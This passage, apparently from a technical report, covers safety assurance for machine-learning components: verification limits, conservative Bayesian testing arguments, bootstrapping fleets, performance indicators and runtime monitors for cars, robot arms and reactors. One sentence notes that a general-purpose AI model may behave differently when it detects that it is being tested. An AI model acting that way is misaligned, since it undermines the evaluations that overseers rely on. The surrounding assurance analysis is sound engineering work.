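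These networks are far larger than those of 2017, but the questions about them are often narrower. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of possible encounters, whereas a typical question about an image classifier is whether its answer stays the same when every pixel of one picture changes by a tiny amount. Even for ACAS Xu, a larger region can take much longer to verify. Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove that one network's advisory stayed the same when its inputs changed by up to 0.01, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

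Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take up about 4 GB, before the verifier stores any of its calculations. They reduced peak memory use by 34–39% on some wide networks by dividing the weights between two graphics processors. They also obtained a complete proof for a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes.

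Rounding is also a problem, because verifiers usually reason about exact numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds them. In earlier verification competitions, the organisers allowed for this with a tolerance, so they could in principle accept both a proof of a property and a counterexample to it. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe stricter rules, but concede that results very close to a limit can still depend on the software that runs the network. A safety case should therefore include a margin, for instance by proving a limit of 2.9 when the true limit is 3. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues still regard the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

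### From a proved property to the hazard

Even with faster verifiers, engineers would still have to specify what to prove. The ACAS Xu inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can define "close and directly ahead" with a few inequalities. The input to a car's camera network is an array of pixels. To prove that the network recognises every pedestrian, an engineer would first have to define which arrays show a pedestrian, and nobody can write a definition that covers every case, including a man in a wheelchair, a child in a dinosaur costume and a woman pushing a bicycle.

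Rueß and Burton use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people want a system to do and what its specification requires. They argue that engineers cannot fully specify the right behaviour for an open environment such as a street, because it changes over time and contains situations nobody has foreseen. A flawless proof can still be about the wrong requirement, as with the software in the 737 MAX.

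Engineers often prove that a network is robust to small changes in pixel values, instead of proving that it detects pedestrians, because they can define robustness without defining a pedestrian. But when a person takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels change by large amounts, so the proof no longer applies. A network can also be robust and still wrong, giving the same incorrect answer for a picture and all its slight variations. Bloomfield and Rushby object that accurate perception matters, not robustness. They add that robustness proofs have not scaled to anything like the object detector of a self-driving car.

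A proof about a network also does not cover the sensors that supply its inputs. Suppose engineers have proved that a network never issues "clear of conflict" for an aircraft less than a kilometre ahead. If the radar reports an aircraft at 300 metres as being 3 kilometres away, the network may issue "clear of conflict" without contradicting the proof. Rueß and Burton mention lens flare, which distorts camera images, and manhole covers, which cause false radar reflections, as sources of sensor error. A written exclusion should therefore list sensor accuracy among its conditions. Katz and colleagues also left open whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advisories avoids a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move afterwards.

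### Relying on training

Developers who rely on training add examples of the dangerous situation, penalise the dangerous output, and continue until the failure stops appearing. This often makes a system much safer and reduces how often other protections have to act. But it does not give developers a mechanism to cite when they document the exclusion.

A large and varied set of examples makes the argument more plausible but doesn't change its nature. Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt the quality of many such sets, which are so large that developers often have another AI system label them. The network then learns that system's mistakes. If a system keeps learning in service, even good evidence soon goes out of date. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to show that every possible change in such a system's behaviour would be safe.

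### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches to assurance. From what they call the dependability perspective, engineers must understand a critical component almost completely before they can trust it. Since nobody understands learned components that well, engineers should trust them as little as possible and surround them with simpler equipment they understand. From the trustworthiness perspective, careful training, testing and analysis can justify some trust in the learned component itself. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability perspective but see merit in both, and regard them as the ends of a spectrum.

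Proponents of "guaranteed safe AI", who include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want stronger guarantees than testing can provide. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative.

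Under the proposal, engineers could check each plan a network produces without having to understand what happens inside the network. The check relies on a world model, and Bloomfield and Rushby regard getting that model right as the fundamental problem, because a check against a faulty model is worthless and learned perception has to supply much of the model in an open environment. They also expect that a very advanced AI system might represent the world in terms that do not match human ones, making the two hard to compare.

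A proponent can reply that a model may be conservative instead of exact. For example, it might be built on the assumption that any pedestrian may run at 3 m/s in any direction at any moment. A car that needs three seconds to stop would then have to allow for 9 metres of movement by everyone nearby. The proof might be sound, but the car could hardly drive past a busy pavement. The model would also still have to include every pedestrian, even one that the cameras had missed.

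The dependability perspective has a similar weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they are torn between simple safeguards, which engineers can assure but which intervene too crudely, and better ones that rely on learned perception, which nobody can assure. They also consider it infeasible to guard a future artificial general intelligence this way. If they are right, proponents of guaranteed safe AI have good reason to look for another approach.

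Guaranteed safe AI is most convincing where a good model already exists, as it does for the motion of an aircraft or a robot arm. There, its proponents and critics would probably build similar systems, with a conventional checker that does not rely on the network being correct. For a car in traffic, the proponents still have to show that anyone can build an adequate world model. Until they do, a safety case cannot use the proposal to justify an exclusion.

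### Which arguments survive the nuclear rule

The IAEA does not accept a claim of physical impossibility that relies on active components or operator actions. An active component needs power, a signal or movement to do its job, so any computer is active. If the rule applied to learned systems, it would divide the four arguments as follows:

| Argument | As grounds for "physically impossible" | As grounds for "extremely unlikely" |
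|---|---|---|
| Remove the means | Yes, if only passive features keep the component from causing harm | Yes, for example with a reliable interlock on the power supply |
| Bound the output | Only with a passive limit, such as a steel stop | Yes, if the limit is reliable and independent of the network |
| Prove a property | No | As one obstacle among several, if the property covers the hazard |
| Rely on training | No | Not by itself |

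A proof about a network applies to particular weights, and a physical computer still has to run the network with those weights correctly. A memory fault could change a weight, and a software update could replace all of them. The ACAS Xu hybrids have the same problem, because a computer also has to look up the table correctly.

The details of a design can also determine whether it counts as passive. A gearbox that cannot move a robot arm faster than 0.25 m/s is passive, but a program that enforces the same limit is not.

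Designers can often give a robot arm a passive limit, such as a steel stop, and still have a useful machine. A car that drives among pedestrians has to be heavy and fast enough to kill, and a passive limit cannot restrict it only when someone is in the road. Its designers therefore cannot claim that hitting a pedestrian is physically impossible. They can argue at most that it is extremely unlikely, and much of their evidence will have to come from testing.

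## Justifying an exclusion by testing

Suppose engineers run a system for *n* hours without a failure. If its failure rate were a constant λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failures would be about e^(−λ*n*). That chance falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3, so the engineers can reject any rate above 3/*n* with 95% confidence, but not lower rates.

### What testing alone can show

To claim at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the figure used in aviation, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would take 340 years. The classic statements of this problem are two papers from 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by Ricky Butler and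 George Finelli. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) summarise the argument in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Nobody could show convincingly that aircraft software had no faults, or test it enough to show that the remaining faults would hardly ever cause a catastrophe.

Western aviation authorities don't ask for statistics about design faults, and accept software if its developers followed demanding guidelines. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for evidence of good development practice and for independent checks, including statistical testing. It can ask for statistical testing because a single protection system in a nuclear plant usually has a lower reliability target, with other layers of defence around it.

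Testing is a weak basis for predictions. Bloomfield and Rushby write that if engineers know nothing else about a system, *n* hours without a failure give it only about an even chance of running another *n* hours without one.

Cars would also need a discouraging amount of testing. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, calculated that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it matches that rate. Strigini (2021) translates this into 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars at 25 mph. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may expect self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing a hundredfold improvement would take the same 100 cars 1,250 years.

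### Combining tests with prior confidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, for instance from the design arguments in the previous section. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results without assuming more than the engineers know. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gave an early version. Rushby, in his notes at SRI, calls a later version "the best explanation we have for how assurance actually works".

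The assessor's confidence in fault-freeness, written *p* in the first section, is *c* here. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) calls a robot's fault-freeness "catastrophic-failure-freeness".

Suppose the system now handles *m* demands without failing. If *x* is the unknown chance that a faulty system would do this, the formula from the first section gives the probability of a clean record as

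*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*

The assessor wants to know whether the system will survive *k* times as many demands again. A faulty system that fails with the same probability on every demand survives all (*k* + 1)*m* demands with probability *x*^(*k*+1). The probability of a clean record over the whole period is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*x*^(*k*+1). Dividing this by the probability of passing the tests gives the chance that a system which has passed them will survive the next *km* demands:

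(*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*^(*k*+1)) / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*)

*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) derives this formula and uses the value of the unknown *x* that gives the lowest answer. The formula gives 100% if *x* is 0, because a faulty system would certainly have failed the tests, so a system that passed them must be fault-free. It also gives 100% if *x* is 1, because even a faulty system would never fail. The lowest answer comes from a value in between, where faults are rare enough to escape the tests but frequent enough to cause a failure later.

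For *c* = 0.9 and *k* = 10, the lowest value occurs when *x* is about 0.78:

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.78¹¹) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.78) ≈ 0.927

If the engineers ran 1,000 tests, this worst case is a system that fails about once in 4,000 demands. It has a 78% chance of passing all the tests, but only about an 8% chance of handling the next 10,000 demands without failing.

An assessor may not know a faulty system's probability of failure, or even how likely each possible value is. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that this uncertainty cannot lower the predicted chance of survival below what a single fixed value would give, if both imply the same overall chance of passing the tests. If *x* is the chance that a faulty system passes the tests, its chance of also surviving later operation *k* times as long is *x*^(*k*+1), and the average of *x*^(*k*+1) is never smaller than the (*k*+1)th power of the average of *x*.

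An assessor who treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely for a faulty system will become confident far too quickly, because this assumes that most faulty systems would fail within a few tests. A faulty system would fail on half of all demands on average. With *c* = 0.9, 1,000 clean tests and 10,000 demands to come, the assumption gives a 99.99% chance of survival, compared with 92.7% in the worst case. The worst case also depends on what is being calculated. The *x* that minimises the chance of survival may give an optimistic answer for something else, such as the updated confidence in fault-freeness.

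### Why the bound falls back to the prior confidence

The formula gives these guaranteed chances of surviving *k* times as many demands as the system has already passed:

| *k* | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.9 | *c* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 59.6% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 51.6% | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| 1,000 | 50.2% | 90.1% | 99.0% |

Each column falls towards *c*. As the future period gets longer, the most dangerous fault becomes one that causes failures more rarely, because such a fault can pass the tests almost every time and still have long enough to cause a failure later. In the formula, the worst *x* moves towards 1 while *x*^(*k*+1) moves towards 0, which leaves *c*/1. If a system's life is much longer than its tests, clean test results can't raise confidence in the lifetime claim noticeably above the confidence the assessor had before testing.

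The limit matters less for a system that seldom has to act. A nuclear protection system may face only 100 demands in its lifetime. With *c* = 0.9 and 1,000 clean tests, *k* is 0.1 and the guaranteed chance of survival is about 99.6%. A car or a robot arm faces more demands in a month than most engineers could run as controlled tests.

Rushby says that 90% prior confidence lets an assessor be "reasonably confident" of surviving ten times as many demands as the system has already passed. But the prior confidence accounted for 90 points of the table's 92.7% before any testing. Tests provide stronger evidence against gross faults. A faulty system that failed on 1% of demands would have about one chance in 23,000 of passing 1,000 tests. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that users and regulators would want this kind of reassurance about the 10% of cases in which the exclusion is wrong.

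A single failure of the excluded kind invalidates the argument, because *c* drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage. When a supposedly fault-free product fails, engineers normally withdraw it, look for the fault and start a new argument for the repaired version.

The calculation is only as good as the value of *c*. If developers cannot justify any confidence that a learned component is fault-free, *c* is zero and so is the guaranteed chance of survival. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed an experiment to check whether confidence in fault-freeness predicts failure-free operation. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Salako and Muhammad extended the mathematics to further worst cases, but an assessor still has to supply the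 prior confidence.

### Bootstrapping

Operators can start using a system before they have enough confidence for its whole lifetime. They begin with a few copies and use each period of safe operation to justify a longer period or a larger fleet, which engineers call bootstrapping. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system that must run for 10⁹ hours over its life, but for only 10⁵ hours in its first year, when few copies exist. With the tenfold multiplier, 10⁴ hours of testing would be enough to begin, which ten copies could complete in six weeks. Operators could then use the first year's record to justify the second year.

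Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future operation that the record can support. If the operator wants 95% confidence and starts with *c* = 0.92, the horizon is five times the past operation. Their example is an invented fleet of vehicles for a restricted site such as a mine. Five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, and these 120 vehicle-months support 600 more. The same five vehicles would take ten years to use up the 600, but if the operator adds ten vehicles every month, the fleet uses them up in about ten months. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

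Steady growth has a similar effect on any fleet. Total operation then grows with the square of time, so a horizon of five times the past operation lasts only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times as long as the past operation did. Operators who plan by the calendar could easily overestimate how long their evidence will last.

Bootstrapping does not remove the limit on lifetime claims. On the first day, the guaranteed chance that the fleet will never fail is still *c*. The later figures look good only because they are calculated on the assumption that every earlier stage went well. If the system has a dangerous fault, the operators may discover it when the catastrophe they had excluded happens.

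According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Koopman accepts bootstrapping that starts from justified prior confidence, but not bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. He also objects that early users bear more risk than later ones. Even if their cars are identical to later ones, less is known about them, and early users are the first to suffer from any dangerous fault. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the estimated risk is higher at first, but reply that it is tolerable from the beginning and that safe operation reduces the estimate.

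This reply is convincing only if the starting confidence is high enough for the harm involved. With *c* = 0.9, the guaranteed 92.7% still allows a 7.3% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in the next period. Few people would call that tolerable if the failure could kill someone, especially a pedestrian, who has not agreed to take this risk as early users may have.

### Self-driving cars

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. They did not assume that a car might be fault-free, since a burst tyre can kill people however good the software is. Instead they started from an assessor's confidence that the car meets an engineering goal of one hundredth of the death rate of human drivers. They then calculated how far the cars would have to drive without a death before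 the assessor could be 95% confident that they were at least as safe as human drivers:

| Prior confidence in the engineering goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| None used (RAND's classical method) | 275 million |

The worst case here is a car only just more dangerous than a human driver, which is the hardest to detect. After 69 million miles, it would have about a 47% chance of a clean record, while a car that met the goal would have a 99% chance. A clean record therefore roughly doubles the odds that the car meets the goal, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, which is just enough to raise confidence from 90% to 95%. An assessor who started with 95% confidence would need no test miles. The reduction from RAND's figure therefore comes from the prior confidence, which someone has to justify.

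Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence that a system has no dangerous faults could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify in the usual way. But a conventional emergency brake still depends on a system that detects pedestrians. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have substantial confidence that a car for public roads has no dangerous faults. For such cars, they recommend the formula only as an approximation during early trials. In their example, the assessor has 80% confidence that the accident rate is below 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, and the approximation holds for the first million kilometres.

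The number of miles required also rises steeply once people die in the tests. If 43 people die while developers are trying to show that their cars are 20% safer than human drivers, RAND's method requires about 5 billion miles, and Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. The assessor can never use this prior to claim that the cars are safer than the engineering goal, however far they drive.

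The method is more practical for modest claims. For an industrial or farm vehicle in a restricted area, the developers might want to claim no more than one failure per 1,000 miles. If they are already 90% confident that the vehicle fails no more than once per 10,000 miles, fewer than 1,000 miles of driving without a failure would be enough to support the claim.

### What the calculations assume about the tests

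These calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of real use, that the judge of the tests recognises every failure, and that the future will resemble the past. Updates, retraining and rare inputs can undermine each assumption:

| Assumption | Updates | Retraining | Rare inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests are a random sample of real use. | A car that can now use motorways meets situations that the old tests did not cover. | Developers who add test cases to the training data can no longer use them as independent tests. | A random sample may not contain any. |
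| The judge recognises every failure. | A new feature can change what counts as a failure. | If the same AI system labels the training data and the tests, its mistakes look like correct answers. | People and software may misjudge a situation they have never seen. |
| The future resembles the past. | The clean record belongs to the old software. | New weights can change the response to any input, including inputs that the old network handled well. | A rare input can become common, for example when a new kind of scooter goes on sale. |

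A general-purpose AI model may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

#### Updates and new surroundings

Developers want to reuse the record of an earlier version. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim in the table of miles. A new version needs no test miles if the developers are certain it is no worse, about 19 million if they are 99% sure, and about 170 million if they are only 80% sure, which is far more than the old version needed.

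This seemingly absurd result arises because the old version started with 90% confidence in the engineering goal, while the new one has only the 80% confidence that it is no worse. If the developers could justify 90% confidence in the new version directly, they would be better off throwing the old record away, since the new version too would need only 69 million miles. But they can't assume that confidence just because the old version had it.

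A larger record from the old surroundings doesn't necessarily help. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an assessor with 80% prior confidence in a vehicle's safety and 90% confidence that its new surroundings are no more dangerous than the old. After 200 clean test scenarios in the new surroundings, the assessor's confidence in the vehicle's safety is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old surroundings raises it to about 89.9%, but it levels off as more are added.

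A new version may also be less safe than the last, even if every earlier version was an improvement. Developers often count disengagements, the occasions when a test driver takes over from the car, and the rate usually falls over the years. Zhao and colleagues warn that a single update can reverse this trend, and that a forecast from past data will not show the reversal until the next failure. Test drivers also trust a better car more, so they may take over less often even when they should.

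#### Judging failures

It can be hard to tell whether a system failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Engineers can see what happens after the monitor allows a manoeuvre, but if it brakes and nothing happens, they can't see whether the car would have hit someone. They have to simulate what would have happened, and the result depends on how well they model the car and everyone around it.

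The records also need to show the type of each failure. In Salako and Muhammad's invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor twice intervenes when it shouldn't and twice fails to intervene when it should. A log that recorded only "four failures" wouldn't distinguish an unnecessary stop from a missed pedestrian. Salako and Muhammad show that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

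#### Rare inputs and similar tests

Rushby mentions, from hearsay, a set of test scenarios in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents and the other half required 5,287. If those 5,287 cases were equally common, a random sample of 1,000 accidents would include only about 9% of them. Developers could test the 26 common cases thoroughly and still know very little about the other half of the accidents.

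Tests can also resemble each other too closely. Engineers learn less about a robot arm from a thousand approaches by the same worker in the same light than from a thousand approaches by different people. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor does not assume that the tests are independent. For a nuclear protection system that the assessor is 70% confident is fault-free, more tests without a failure never reduce confidence in a given limit on its failure probability. But for a system that cannot be fault-free, a very long record without failures can reduce that confidence. One possible explanation is that so many successes may suggest that the tests were nearly all alike.

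### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Engineers can sometimes estimate how often a failure would occur without waiting for it to happen. In one method, importance sampling, they deliberately test rare situations, then correct for how seldom those situations occur in real use. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work that used this method to test self-driving cars.

Suppose the makers of the trained robot arm worry about people who crouch in poor light. A worker crouches in one approach in 1,000, and the light is poor in one in 1,000. If the two are independent, they coincide once in a million approaches. The makers stage 10,000 approaches with a crouching worker in poor light, and the arm never hits anyone. With 95% confidence, the arm hits someone in at most 3 in 10,000 such approaches, so this situation adds at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the probability of a strike on each approach. The makers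 would need ten billion approaches without a strike to establish such a low figure by ordinary testing.

The weak point of the calculation is the assumed frequency of the situation. During a power cut, the light is poor and people may crouch to look for the fuse box. If everyone crouched whenever the light was poor, poor light and crouching would coincide once in 1,000 approaches, and the makers' limit would be a thousand times too low. The calculation also does not cover situations that nobody thought of staging.

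Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use a related method for learned classifiers. They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should receive the same label. For each cell *i*, they estimate how often inputs in real use fall into it, *w*ᵢ, and what share of the cell the classifier gets wrong, *e*ᵢ. The probability of an error on a random input is then the sum over all the cells:

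*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + *w*₃*e*₃ + …

Many of the verifiers in the previous section look for any wrong answer in a region, whereas Dong and colleagues estimate the proportion of wrong answers. They tested their method with simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. The method gives a sensible estimate only if the cell frequencies *w*ᵢ are right. The worker under a grey tarpaulin might belong to a cell with no recorded examples. If the engineers then estimate that cell's frequency as zero, the cell adds nothing to the total, even if the classifier always misses him.

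*CUBICS* (2026) describes a more recent method for estimating a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. It combines Bayesian statistics with subjective logic, which represents uncertainty explicitly alongside belief. Separate estimates can keep a car's good record on dry motorways from hiding a poor one on wet city streets at night. Engineers still have to choose the situations and collect data for each.

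Another approach is to extrapolate from near misses. Suppose that in a million test approaches the arm comes within 40 cm of a worker 100 times, within 30 cm ten times and within 20 cm once. If coming 10 cm closer is always ten times rarer, the arm would touch someone about once in 100 million approaches. But this estimate assumes that strikes are closer versions of the near misses. If the controller avoids reflective vests instead of people, near misses with people in vests don't show that the arm will hit someone without one.

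These methods all estimate a frequency, so under the IAEA's rules their estimates could not justify an exclusion by themselves. They can still help an assessor judge the risk if the exclusion is wrong. Suppose she is 90% confident that the arm is fault-free, and estimates that a faulty arm would hit someone once in 100 million approaches. The overall chance of a strike in a million approaches is then about 0.1 × 1%, or one in 1,000. If the real frequency for a faulty arm is a thousand times higher, the chance is almost 10%, and the estimate has added almost nothing to her original confidence.

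## Monitoring whether an exclusion still holds

An exclusion that is sound when a system enters service can later become false. A maintenance crew might fit a longer gripper to the short robot arm, or dust might build up on the trained arm's camera. Operators therefore need surveillance, which checks that the facts behind an exclusion are still true, for example by inspecting a reactor vessel for cracks. A runtime monitor, by contrast, tracks the learned component during operation and intervenes to stop the failure, for instance by cutting the power.

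Surveillance supports an exclusion by checking whether it still holds. Engineers who install a runtime monitor accept that the learned component may fail, so they can no longer exclude that failure. At most they can exclude the accident, and the safety case should then include the monitor as part of the mechanism that prevents it. Surveillance also allows more time, since engineers may take a week to study a trend, while a runtime monitor may have a tenth of a second to apply the brakes.

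The same software can both intervene and warn. Bloomfield and Rushby describe checks that trigger an intervention when a critical claim fails, and similar checks that only give a warning when a lesser claim fails.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 requires developers of autonomous products to define safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that such an indicator is a measured quantity compared with a threshold to help assess a particular claim in the safety case. "Near misses per month" therefore becomes an indicator only when someone sets a limit and names the claim that is in doubt above it.

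In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a self-driving car, the critical claim is that the car does not hit pedestrians, and a lesser claim is that it stays at least one metre away from them. Passing someone at 80 centimetres harms nobody, but it shows that something is not working as intended. Frequent violations of the lesser claim by one car may mean that its sensors are dirty or faulty, while frequent violations across the whole fleet probably mean that the design or the safety case is wrong. The operator should therefore count violations for each car and across the fleet.

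The threshold for reopening a safety case has to allow for chance. Suppose the trained arm's safety case claims that the arm comes within 20 cm of a worker once in a million approaches. If the claim is true, there is a 26% chance of two or more such events in the next million approaches, but only a 2% chance of four or more, so four would be a reasonable threshold. The short arm's threshold needs no such allowance, because a single measured reach of more than 1.5 metres contradicts its safety case.

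### Leaving the operational design domain

An autonomous system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its designers intend it to work in. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, show how to make these conditions measurable for a self-parking car. They start from a collision with a pedestrian, work back to the conditions that could contribute to it, and choose a measure for each: lux for light, centimetres per hour for rain, visibility for fog and snow, and kilometres per hour for speed. For example, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 cm per hour, and fog is in the worst class when visibility is below 60 metres.

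They then use simulated drives to refine the boundaries automatically. The results show why an engineer should read such boundaries before a car relies on them. Taken literally, one rule puts the car outside its domain above 43.79 km/h, but another puts it back inside above 56.64 km/h if no more than 1.84 cm of rain falls per hour.

Some conditions are hard to measure. Adelard points out that a developer can easily specify "good lighting" for an image recognition system, but software may be unable to tell whether a given image meets the condition. The designers can choose a narrower domain that is easier to check, or change the surroundings. For the trained arm, they could install more lamps and a light meter that stops the arm below 200 lux.

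If the light fails and the arm stops, the event is consistent with the exclusion, because the arm behaved as described in the safety case. But if the arm keeps moving below 200 lux even once, a condition of the exclusion has failed and the case should be reopened. Frequent stops are also a reason to reopen it if the designers assumed stops would be rare, since every power cut is another chance for the light meter to fail.

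### Changes in the input data

A factory can stay within all the limits of the domain while the mix of situations changes. This matters because learned components usually do best on the inputs that were most common in training. Adelard concludes that the description of the operating environment must include both the environment's limits and how often each kind of input occurs. The mix can change abruptly when a plant adopts a new way of working, or slowly as a sensor degrades. Training on a wider range of data can make a component less sensitive to such changes, but may make it less accurate in ordinary conditions.

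Operators can measure the share of inputs in each category and compare it with the share assumed in the safety case. In the earlier example of a worker crouching in poor light, the makers' tests put the chance of a strike at no more than 3 in 10,000 such approaches. Suppose the safety case allows this situation to add no more than 10⁻⁹ to the probability of a strike on each approach. The situation can then arise at most 3.3 times in a million approaches, and the case should be reopened if it arises more often.

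Someone has to count these situations reliably. If the arm's own camera cannot detect a worker crouching in the dark, its log will contain no such cases, even when they occur. The makers could use a separate infrared camera for the count.

### Adelard's monitor architecture

For the UK nuclear regulator, Adelard describes three kinds of runtime monitor:

- An environment monitor checks that the surroundings and the inputs are within the range in which the component is safe.
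- A health monitor looks inside the component for signs of uncertainty or strain.
- A behaviour monitor checks that the outputs stay within limits known to be safe.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) had used the same division in safety case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl. They also listed "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the argument for the monitors.

Adelard's monitors track three regions. In the safe region, the system cannot cause the hazard. In the effective region, specifications and tests indicate that the component works well. The operational envelope covers normal use and should lie inside the other two.

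Suppose a learned controller adjusts the flow of cooling water in a tank. The tank is safe below 90°C, tests have covered temperatures up to 85°C, and normal operation stays below 80°C. At 82°C the controller is outside its normal range but may recover without help. The monitor has to start a shutdown by 85°C, because the controller is untested at higher temperatures. If the temperature can rise by half a degree per second and a shutdown takes ten seconds, starting later could also let the tank exceed 90°C. The controller may still behave badly below 85°C on an untested combination of inputs, so the monitor has to watch the temperature continuously.

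Once a monitor finds a problem, the system must either reach a safe state or hand control to something else. Adelard expects a person will usually take over, because if a conventional program could do the same job, the designers would have used it from the start. The handover works only if the person has enough time and is paying attention. The operator in Tempe was not paying attention.

Health monitors are the weakest of the three. Many learned components report a confidence value with each answer, but Adelard warns against treating this value as a probability or basing a reliability calculation on it. The value comes from the component itself or depends on its outputs, so it is subject to the same doubts as the component.

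### The "possibly perfect" channel

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that a monitor can add more to a safety case than its own test record would suggest. One of its authors faced the problem of assessing a two-channel system in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so the requirement was that it fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might believe, though not with certainty, that it has no design faults.

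Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of two complex systems. Some demands are harder than others, so when one system fails, the demand is probably a hard one and the other system is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this difficulty by using a different quantity for the simple system, the probability that it is imperfect. Write *p*A for the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand and *p*B for the probability that the simple system contains any fault that could make it fail. If the simple system is perfect, the two together never fail. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails every time the complex system does. Then

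probability that both fail on a demand ≤ *p*A × *p*B

The two probabilities can be multiplied because imperfection is a property of the simple system as a whole, not of a particular demand. If both probabilities are known, a failure of the complex system on one demand gives no evidence about whether the simple system is perfect.

The complex system could be a learned component. Suppose a learned controller would take an unmanned aircraft out of its permitted airspace on one flight in 1,000, and the conventional override at the boundary has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. The aircraft then leaves the airspace on at most one flight in 100,000.

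Here again, confidence that the override is perfect matters more over many flights than a low failure rate. With that confidence, the chance of at least one escape in 10,000 flights is at most about 1%, compared with 10% at a constant rate of one escape per 100,000 flights.

The bound needs several assumptions:

- The learned component's failure rate comes from tests that are a random sample of real use, with a reliable judge of failure.
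- The monitor is simple enough for engineers to specify and verify completely.
- "Perfect" means that the monitor always prevents the hazard, so a correct program for the wrong requirement does not count.
- The monitor can bring the system to a safe state without help from the learned component.
- The two share almost no equipment, and nothing that overrides the monitor.
- An assessor's doubts about one are independent of her doubts about the other.

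The last assumption is often false. If the learned component fails in a test, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, which would also reduce her confidence in the monitor. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, addresses the same difficulty for a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a separate probability that both channels fail from a common cause. They suggest 1 in 100,000, which doubles the result in their example to about 2 in 100,000. Making both channels ten times better would then reduce the total only to about 1 in 100,000, because the common cause would account for nearly all of it.

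A fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows how a working monitor can be useless. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks had plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps computed the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

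False alarms can themselves be dangerous. A monitor may be needed only once a year, but a faulty one can intervene unnecessarily at any moment. An engineer who claims that a monitor is perfect should say whether the claim covers unnecessary interventions as well as missed ones.

### Monitors that share sensors or training data

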